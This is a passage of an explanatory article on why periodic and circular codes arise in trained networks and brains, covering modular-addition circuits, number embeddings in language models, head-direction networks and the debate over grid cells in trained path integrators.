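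Rotations make path integration simple because their angles add. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025), a step Δr rotates the code by an angle q · Δr, where the vector q sets the direction and spacing of the wave. After any sequence of steps, the total rotation is the dot product of q and the net displacement, so it doesn't depend on the route. For heading, turns of 50°, −20° and 30° rotate the code by 60°, as a single 60° turn would. In modular addition, the second number similarly rotates the code for the first by an angle that depends on the frequency.

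However, this argument applies only to codes with linear updates, and a nonlinear network can work in other ways. A large enough network could memorise every sum, as Nanda's transformer at first memorised its training pairs.

### Why each neuron has one frequency

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) explained why training might select sines and cosines from the many possible solutions. A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all pairs of input numbers, between the score of the right answer and the highest score of a wrong answer. Scaling up all the weights would increase the margin without improving the network, so the comparison is between networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem shows that, as the penalty on weights becomes very small, the networks that best satisfy the training objective approach the largest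 possible margin.

They analysed a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. For numbers a and b, a single neuron adds the following to the score of answer c:

(u(a) + v(b))² w(c)

A neuron's average contribution to the gap between right and wrong answers is proportional to a sum over frequencies, in which each term is the product of the strengths of u, v and w at that frequency. Their phases also have to match. The penalty limits the sum of the squared strengths. If a neuron divides this sum equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2, so the two products together give only 71% of what a single frequency would. The contribution is therefore largest when the neuron uses only one frequency.

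Across the whole network, however, spreading strength over more frequencies can increase the margin. Under the measure of weight size that Morwani and colleagues used, the strengths of the frequencies have a fixed total. Modulo 7, putting all of that strength into one frequency gives a margin of 0.38, and splitting it equally between two gives 0.80. Splitting it equally among all three gives 1.17, because every wrong answer then has the same low score. Morwani and colleagues proved that, with at least 4(p − 1) neurons for addition modulo a prime p, every network with the largest margin uses all the frequencies and gives each neuron exactly one.

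Their trained networks agreed closely with the theorem when they used squaring and the matching penalty. In a ReLU network trained with ordinary weight decay on addition modulo 71, each neuron's strongest frequency typically held about 90% of that neuron's power. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the result to sums of more than two numbers, but the number of neurons required by the proof grows exponentially with the number of terms. Sums of k numbers modulo p require 2²ᵏ⁻¹(p − 1)/2 neurons, or 2,944 for four numbers modulo 47.

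The theorem explains single-frequency neurons better than it explains which frequencies a transformer uses. Nanda's transformer mainly used five frequencies, which would give a margin of 0.48 if they shared the total strength equally, compared with 1.01 for all 56. This difference doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof assumes a network that has no attention and trains on every pair, while Nanda's model had attention and trained on 30% of the pairs.

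Morwani and colleagues also proved a version of this result for other operations, such as shuffling cards, where the order of two shuffles matters. In that case, the neurons specialise in larger matrices that combine in the same way as the shuffles. For addition that wraps around, the result gives circles.

### Which frequencies come first

The margin describes only the end of training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how training proceeds in two-layer networks that start with very small weights. The loss in these networks stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly. During a flat period, most neurons barely affect the output, but each one's weights gradually align with some part of the answer that the network still gets wrong. Once a neuron's weights align closely enough, they grow quickly and the loss drops.

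For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues represented 0 by a template, a list of p numbers, and every other number a by the same list shifted cyclically by a places. The template is a sum of waves. A neuron's best possible match to a wave of strength s is proportional to s³. The estimated waiting time is proportional to 1/s³, so halving the strength makes the wait about eight times as long.

One test of this used p = 20 and a template made of three waves, with one, three and five cycles and strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves in that order. Learning a wave of strength s reduces the loss by s²/p, so the three drops should be 5, 1.25 and 0.31. Six neurons are enough to reproduce one wave exactly, and the network had 18. These neurons divided into groups by frequency, with their phases spread out.

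In most modular-addition experiments, the template is a single 1 followed by zeros. All of its waves are equally strong, so no frequency has an advantage under the theory. This fits the finding by He and colleagues that random differences in the starting weights and phases determine which frequency a neuron learns. However, if the number vectors a model has learned from text already contain a strong wave with a period of 10, the theory suggests that an addition circuit would learn that period first. Kunin and colleagues did not test this, and their method is an approximation that they proved exact only for a simpler kind of network.

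### Ripples from packing

A language model has to distinguish many character counts using only a few directions, and a plain circle is not enough when it holds too many values. Gurnee and colleagues analysed this problem using an idealised set of 150 points on a circle, where each point should be similar to its near neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. This arrangement needs 150 dimensions.

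The table of similarities is circulant, so the best version in five dimensions keeps a constant and the two slowest pairs of waves. If these five components are equally strong, the similarity between two points separated by an angle θ is

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

With the constant and two pairs of waves, the similarity between two points falls from 1 to zero when they are 72° apart, reaches −0.25 at about 104° and rises again to 0.2 at 180°. Opposite points are then more similar than points a moderate distance apart, as Gurnee and colleagues found in the count curve. With only the constant and one pair of waves, the similarity wouldn't reach zero until 120°. The second pair therefore makes nearby values easier to separate, but it also creates unwanted similarity between distant ones. As Claude 3.5 Haiku refines its count over the first few layers, the similarity between neighbouring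 counts becomes more sharply peaked and the ripples become stronger, as this account predicts.

Gurnee and colleagues also produced ripples without using waves. They simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the others. The points settled into a rippled loop, which looked like the seam of a baseball when the researchers reduced the space to three dimensions.

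But a single matrix generally can't move every point on such a loop to the next one, and the attention heads that detect the end of a line depend on a matrix that does this. If the loop is made of sines and cosines, a matrix can do it by rotating each sine-cosine pair by its own amount. Packing alone therefore explains the ripples but not the heads' ability to compare the count with the line width. That comparison requires the curve to be close to a sum of sines and cosines, as it is in Claude.

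The theory of word statistics also predicts ripples, but of different sizes. With σ = 1, the second pair of waves has 27% of the variance of the first, and later pairs fade gradually. In the idealised packing problem, the pairs have almost equal variance until all the dimensions are used, and there are no further pairs. A researcher could measure these proportions to see which account fits a given curve better. The statistical account is also harder to apply to character counts, because it concerns words that appear near each other, and no word in the text stands for "34 characters since the last line break".

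### Which argument fits which system

| System | Best-supported explanation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Months and weekdays in language models | Symmetry in word statistics | Whether the model calculates with the circle |
| Modular-addition networks | Rotation and the largest margin | Why transformers keep so few frequencies |
| Character counts | Packing, with a matrix that slides the curve | Why the features widen as the count grows |
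| Grid cells | Rotation for each movement | What holds the pattern in place during sleep |
| The fly's compass | Symmetry in the connections | How the connections stay in balance |

The circles of months and weekdays are the clearest example of a circular representation that can exist without being used for arithmetic. GPT-2 has both circles but can't do arithmetic with months or weekdays, and Llama-3.1-8B does it mostly in decimal. The statistics of text are enough to produce the circles, and a model may use them for another purpose, such as identifying the starting month.

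Karkada and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the next position from past routes would also create Fourier features in an animal's brain, like those of grid cells. If so, experience could explain how the connections between cells acquired their symmetry, but not why the cells keep their places on the torus during sleep, when there is little input to predict from.

Rotation doesn't provide this stability either, because it preserves lengths. If noise makes a code 10% too long, the code will still be 10% too long after any number of rotations. A ring attractor removes such errors because its neurons have a threshold and inhibit one another. A linear update has no equivalent mechanism.

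The size of the eigenvalues matters differently in the two cases. Halving every entry of the co-occurrence matrix shrinks the circle of months but doesn't change its shape. Halving J₁ in a ring attractor from 3 to 1.5 also leaves the sine and cosine eigenvectors unchanged, but the bump fades and the network no longer maintains a heading.

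## Training experiments on what produces periodic codes

Researchers can test explanations like these by training a network several times, changing one factor each time, such as the data, the architecture or the task. If the periodic code still appears, the changed factor did not produce it. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, used this method to study the periods of 2, 5 and 10 that language models use to represent numbers. The title is the biological term for unrelated organisms separately evolving the same trait, as vertebrates and cephalopods did with eyes.

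### The same spikes in unrelated models

The team took each model's embedding vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 and applied a Fourier transform across them. They call a period a spike if it has clearly more power than its neighbours. Every model they examined had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The models included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent language models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and two older word embedding methods, GloVe and FastText. The counts of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same spikes.

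Round numbers probably explain the spikes. If numbers ending in 0 were each three times as common as any other number, a Fourier transform of how often each number occurs would have equally strong spikes at periods of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. But these counts only separate numbers ending in 0 from the rest, so they can't be used to distinguish 23 from 27.

To find out whether the vectors carry more than this, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the remainder when a number is divided by T. They scored each probe by

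κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

which is 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. With T = 10, for example, an accuracy of 55% gives a κ of 50%.

They then trained their own models, each with roughly 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. One was a transformer, one was a Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent design), and one was an LSTM (a recurrent design from 1997).

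| | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | κ for T = 2 | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Number frequencies | Yes | Chance | Chance |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from the LSTM's vectors.

### Why a spike is not enough

Suppose we sort the 1,000 numbers by last digit and average the vectors in each group. Fu and colleagues proved that the total power at period 10 and its harmonics (10/2, 10/3 and so on) equals 1,000 times the variance among these ten averages. If the power is zero, all ten averages are the same, and they conclude that no linear probe can identify the last digit better than chance.

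That conclusion holds for the logistic regression probes they trained, because the best fit ignores the vectors when the averages for odd and even numbers are equal. It does not hold for every linear boundary. If all odd numbers sit at 0 on a line, half the even numbers at −1 and the other half at 1, the two averages are equal, but a cut at −0.5 classifies three-quarters of the numbers correctly.

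The second half of the proof shows that a representation can have arbitrarily high power at period 10 while a linear probe for the last digit does barely better than chance. For example, suppose each number from 0 to 999 is placed at its own value on a line. The numbers ending in 7 average 502 and those ending in 2 average 497, so the power at period 10 is not zero, and stretching the line increases it without limit. But a linear probe can only cut the line into ten segments and assign one digit to each. Every long segment contains all ten last digits in rotation, so the probe gets at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers right. The number line has no visible spike at period 10, because neighbouring periods have similar power, but the same failure occurs in the LSTM, which does have a visible spike.

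For the probe to work, the averages must be far apart compared with the scatter of individual numbers around them. At period 10, the LSTM's best ratio of separation to scatter was about a hundredth of the transformer's. The LSTM's scatter was also very uneven, with 8,569 times as much variance in the widest direction as in the narrowest, and it obscured the periodic signal.

Fu and colleagues warn that several earlier studies, including the one by Nanda and colleagues, inferred modular structure from Fourier spectra. The warning is fair when spectra are the only evidence, but Nanda's team also deleted frequencies and replaced neurons' activations with fitted formulas, so their account of modular addition does not depend on spectra alone.

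### What the training text contributes

The team next trained the same transformer on altered text, or changed how much of the text each token could attend to. The spikes stayed almost identical in every version, but the probe's performance varied.

| Change to the training | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2% |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
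| At most two numbers can interact | 53.0% |
| Windows of eight tokens | 51.7% |
| Windows of four tokens | 47.4% |
| No number can interact with another | 45.0% |
| Windows of two tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number redrawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

The last version keeps only the frequencies, which are enough to produce the spikes but not a readable last digit. When each number could interact with nearby words but not with other numbers, the probe reached 45.0%, so the words around a number carry information about its last digit. When the numbers were replaced with a run from elsewhere, which keeps realistic sequences of numbers but breaks their links to the words, the probe still reached 28.8%. With either source alone, the probe stayed well below the original 85.4%.

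Word2vec, trained on the same text, reached 29.3%. Karkada and colleagues' symmetry theory describes models like word2vec, so it may explain only part of what a transformer learns about numbers.

The probes also did much better for some values of T than for others. In the original transformer, κ was 96.1% for T = 2, 85.4% for T = 10, 63.5% for T = 5 and 34.9% for T = 4, and it was near chance for T = 3, 7 and 9. T = 5 is harder than T = 10 even though the last digit determines the remainder in both cases. The digits 2 and 7 leave the same remainder when divided by 5, but they are opposite each other on a circle with period 10, so no linear score can be high for both. A linear probe for T = 5 therefore needs a separate component with period 5.

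In published models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. Some models also encoded remainders unrelated to the decimal system. Probes scored 99.8% modulo 3 in Llama-3-8B, and 84.4% modulo 7 and 92.0% modulo 9 in DeepSeek-V3. The preference for decimal periods is therefore strongest in small models, and the experiments do not show what the largest models gain from encoding other periods.

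Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of their transformers on addition with six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The one trained on ordinary text learned faster than the one trained on randomly redrawn numbers. This is weak evidence that the readable code helps, because redrawing the numbers also removed everything else the model could have learned about them from context.

### Architecture and optimiser

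The team compared two optimisers, Muon and AdamW, on the original text. An optimiser is the rule that turns errors into changes to a network's weights. The table gives κ for T = 10.

| | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |

Neither optimiser was best for every architecture. The spectra were again nearly the same throughout.

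The LSTM, trained with AdamW, stayed at chance with either 12 layers or 4. Recurrence is not the obstacle, because Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are also recurrent. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as a transformer's residual stream does, raised the LSTM's κ to 85% for T = 2 and 39% for T = 10. It also reduced the ratio of the LSTM's widest to its narrowest scatter from 8,569 to 1,048. It is still unclear why residual connections have this effect.

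### Addition and the tokeniser

Transformers can also learn a readable code from addition alone. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on addition, with numbers of up to nine digits. The tokeniser splits long numbers into tokens of three digits each. For 456,789 + 123,456, the last token of the answer comes from 789 + 456 = 1,245, so the model has to output 245 and carry 1. Each output token is thus a sum modulo 1,000, and a number's remainder modulo 1,000 determines its remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. These models used the same vectors for input and output tokens, so learning to produce the correct output directly shaped the number vectors. With either optimiser, the models showed sharp spikes and nearly perfect probe results for 2, 5 and 10.

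When every number and every sum was below 1,000, each fitted into a single token and no sum wrapped round. The models' spectra then varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights, and the probes' accuracy stayed near chance. One of the AdamW runs still learned to add pairs it had not seen, so a transformer can learn addition even when a linear probe cannot read the last digit from its number vectors.

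What matters is how the tokeniser splits numbers, rather than how many digits they have. With six-digit sums, a tokeniser that split numbers into groups of three digits produced the usual spikes and readable remainders, but one that gave most numbers a single token produced neither.

When the team changed the base to 15, the probes became perfect for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10, so the periods come from the way people write numbers. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this difference to the factors of each base. Addition modulo 10 splits into independent sums modulo 2 and modulo 5, and addition modulo 15 splits into sums modulo 3 and modulo 5, but 16 cannot be split this way because all its factors other than 1 are even. That may explain why shorter cycles were missing in base 16, but not why the model lacked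 a readable code for the whole cycle, since Nanda's network learned circles for the modulus 113, which is prime.

### A recurrent network that learned a compass

Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, trained a network that had to remember a heading, unlike the networks in the experiments above. It had 100 units with random starting connections. At the start of each trial, it received the sine and cosine of the initial heading, and after that only the turning speed. It had to report the sine and cosine of the current heading over 500 time steps of 25 milliseconds, and training penalized high firing rates.

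Training divided the active units into groups. Those that Cueva and colleagues call compass units responded to heading but hardly to turning speed. The others, called shifters, responded to both. One group of shifters was most active during clockwise turns and another during counterclockwise turns. The preferred headings in each group covered the whole circle.

The connections resembled the theoretical wiring of a ring attractor. Compass units excited those with similar preferred headings and inhibited those with opposite ones. Clockwise shifters excited the compass units just clockwise of their preferred heading and inhibited those on the other side, and counterclockwise shifters did the reverse. In the fly, each P-EN neuron connects to a much narrower range of compass neurons, and experimenters had not observed the inhibition on the other side when the study appeared.

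Cueva and colleagues then cut connections while the simulated head was still:

| Connections cut | Effect |
|---|---|
| From compass units | The bump disappeared, then formed again after reconnection, without outside input |
| From clockwise shifters | The bump drifted counterclockwise |
| From counterclockwise shifters | The bump drifted clockwise |
| From both groups of shifters | The compass units held the bump in place |

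The drift shows that the two groups of shifters oppose each other even when the head is still, as in the older theory. The bump's recovery is evidence of attractor dynamics.

The circle is less surprising than the wiring, because the network was trained to output the sine and cosine of heading, which define a circle. The separate groups of cells and the offset connections between them were not specified by the experimenters, but came from training the network to add up turns with non-negative firing rates.

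### Grid cells from navigation

Whether training networks to navigate also produces grid cells has been much more controversial. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a 100-unit network to report an animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction. Some units became active at several places arranged in a lattice. Others were active near a wall or in parallel bands, and most of the rest were active in irregular patterns.

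The lattices were rectangular in a square enclosure and closer to triangular in a triangular or hexagonal one, whereas rats usually have triangular lattices even in square enclosures. The lattices also had fewer repeats than those of real grid cells. The order of development matched rats better. Units that responded to walls appeared before the lattices, and in rats border cells are present about two weeks after birth, while grid cells mature at about four weeks.

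In the same year, Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in a larger network trained to navigate. According to the review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, these units depended on heavy dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and later critics found them no more grid-like than smoothed noise. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues obtained clear hexagonal lattices from recurrent networks with non-negative firing rates. They explained the lattices with the theory of pattern formation, which describes how regular patterns grow from small fluctuations.

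Their networks did not output x and y coordinates. They had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells. The activity of each cell was high at its preferred spot and dipped below zero in a surrounding ring, because the target subtracted a wide bell curve from a narrow one. This choice matters because it favours waves of a particular length. If the narrow curve has width σ, the wide one has width 2σ, and both have the same total, the strength of a wave that advances by k radians per centimetre is

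exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²)

This is zero for very long waves and falls towards zero for very short ones. It is greatest at a wavelength of about 6.5σ, so with σ = 12 cm the preferred wavelength is about 78 cm. A single bell curve has only the first term, which is greatest when k is zero, so it does not favour a repeating pattern.

### The objection and the replies

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained over 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated square enclosure 2.2 metres wide. They varied the architecture, the optimiser, the target and many other settings. Most networks located the animal to within 10 cm, but few developed grid-like units, even though a network needed only one unit above a threshold to count. Lattices appeared only in networks trained to output certain versions of place cells with a surround, and not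 in those trained to output coordinates or place cells with single bell curves.

These versions are a narrow set. The published descriptions gave the two bell curves equal heights, but the code gave them equal totals. With equal heights, the wider curve dominates at long wavelengths, and Schaeffer and colleagues found no lattices. In a finer search among heights that the theory predicts will work, one run out of 1,086 beat the original set-up, but two other runs with the same settings and different random seeds did not.

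In these experiments, the width of the target curve also set the spacing of the lattice. An animal has several modules of grid cells, and the spacing typically grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next, but almost every trained network had only one. When the simulated place cells had several fields of different sizes, as real ones often do, the networks tracked position just as well, but the lattices disappeared.

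The small share of networks with lattices depends on which settings the researchers chose to try, so it does not measure how likely grid cells are. They concentrated their search near settings that had worked before, which should have raised the share. The stronger evidence is that changing the training target could remove the lattice without reducing accuracy.

In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) describe the reply from Sorscher's group. The group treated the dispute as one about fine-tuning and stated that the theory had already predicted the results. They showed lattices across target widths of 11 to 13 cm and included code in which place cells without a surround produced square lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that this code used a different architecture with 50% dropout, and that reducing the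 dropout or changing the learning rate or optimiser removed the lattices without harming path integration. Over widths from 8 to 20 cm, lattices again depended strongly on the width, even in networks as large as those in the reply.

They also tested the claim that non-negative firing favours hexagons. Switching to non-negative units raised the hexagonal scores but raised the square scores more. The most telling result in their reply comes from their opponents' earlier work, in which networks trained on the same place-cell targets developed grid-like units even without a movement signal. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

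*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* gives path integration a smaller but definite role. Targets that favour one wavelength can produce hexagonal lattices without it, but the lattices then fall into two groups rotated by 30° from each other. Adding path integration aligns the lattices, as in a real module. When they are aligned, each active cell and the animal's step together determine which cell should be active next, wherever the animal is. The review also cites evidence from animals, independent of trained networks, that grid cells serve path integration. For example, a genetic change in mice that disrupted grid cells but spared other spatial cells also impaired path integration.

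Other conditions can replace the disputed targets. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) uses one that makes equal steps in any direction change the network's activity by the same amount. According to the review, networks with several aligned modules also need a training objective that stops rewarding further separation between the codes for two places once they are far enough apart. This favours combinations of modules that separate places whose codes are still too similar.

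A trained network can produce a correct-looking lattice through a different mechanism from the brain's. The review describes trained networks that still integrate their path after researchers remove the grid units. In a 2025 analysis by Chu and colleagues, units that respond in parallel bands perform the integration. Each set of bands tracks movement along one direction with an ordinary ring attractor, and the network builds its grid units from the bands. The brain appears to use cells that respond to both grid position and direction of movement, with connections shifted as in the fly's compass. No trained network in the review had developed that mechanism.

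In a published comment on *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a referee points out that if researchers adjust both the task and the biological constraints until a model produces grid cells, the result supports neither choice. They can instead fix realistic constraints and test whether a proposed task produces grid cells, or take the task as known and search for the constraints.

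Comparing a network with brain recordings does not settle the matter either. One group found that path-integrating networks predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are found, nearly as well as data from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted those scores against the effective dimensionality of each network's activity,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. A plain circle scores 2, because it has two equal components. Networks with higher values predicted the mouse cells better, perhaps because a regression with more varied inputs can fit almost anything more closely. Other groups found the same relationship in vision and hearing.

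### A transformer that keeps track of position

In *Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation*, Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2022) trained a modified transformer to predict what an animal would see next. Suppose the animal sees a cat, steps north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig. If it then steps west, it should see the cat again. To predict the cat when that last step is new, the model has to encode that the four steps return the animal to where it started.

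A transformer's attention does not depend on the order of its inputs, so the model needs a position encoding for each one. In the original transformer, these encodings are sines and cosines of the place in the sequence, chosen by the designers. The fifth observation gets the same encoding whether the animal has walked in a square or a straight line. Whittington and colleagues replaced this with an encoding e that each action updates:

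eₜ₊₁ = σ(eₜWₐ)

Here Wₐ is a learned matrix for the action taken, such as a step north, and σ is a function applied to each unit. After the four steps, the encoding can return to its starting value. The team also made attention compare only these encodings and retrieve only the observations, so a matching position retrieves the cat observation.

A transformer trained on many environments with the same layout but different objects learned position encodings with grid-like and band-like maps. The units that compute its attention weights behaved like place cells. Each was active in a small area, and the units active near it changed between environments, as happens with place cells in the hippocampus.

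The recurrent update performs path integration and, in its linear form, would restrict the code to a few Fourier features. Attention serves as a memory that the model searches by position. Whittington and colleagues showed that this arrangement is mathematically close to an existing model of the hippocampus, and they say they base their claim about the brain on this relationship, not on the similar-looking cells.

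An ordinary language model has no such update. Its position encodings follow a fixed scheme based on token order, and its input doesn't mark which words count as steps or include a matrix for each. The grid-like units appeared in the part Whittington and colleagues added, so the experiment does not predict grid cells in GPT-2 or Llama. A language model might still learn something similar in its residual stream from text about routes, but researchers would have to look for it there.

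A more recent model leaves even less to training. In *Vector Quantization in the Brain*, Peng, Dong and Wu (2025) built an image-prediction system in which each action moves a bump across a simulated torus of neurons. They fixed the connections and the bump's movements in advance, and trained only the networks that translate between images and bumps. The system's predictions stayed sharper over long sequences than those of a standard alternative. The grid-like code is therefore useful, but because it was built in, the result is not evidence that learning favours such codes.

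### Data, task or design

Two networks can end up with similar codes because they learned from similar data, because they solve the same task, or because their designers trained them to produce it. Retraining can separate these causes, but comparing finished networks cannot. The spikes in the number vectors came from the data, the change of periods in base 15 came from the task, and the lattices in networks without a movement signal came from the designers' training target.

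A periodic code can have more than one cause. For example, the training target can produce a lattice and path integration can align it. It is therefore more useful to ask which feature of the code each ingredient changes than to look for a single cause.

Neuroscientists can sometimes run a similar test on animals. Cueva and Wei noted that laboratory rats, unlike their network, have presumably experienced enclosures of several shapes. They proposed raising rats in a single square enclosure. If the rats' grid cells formed square lattices, experience would be shaping the code, whereas triangular lattices would point to constraints within the circuit.
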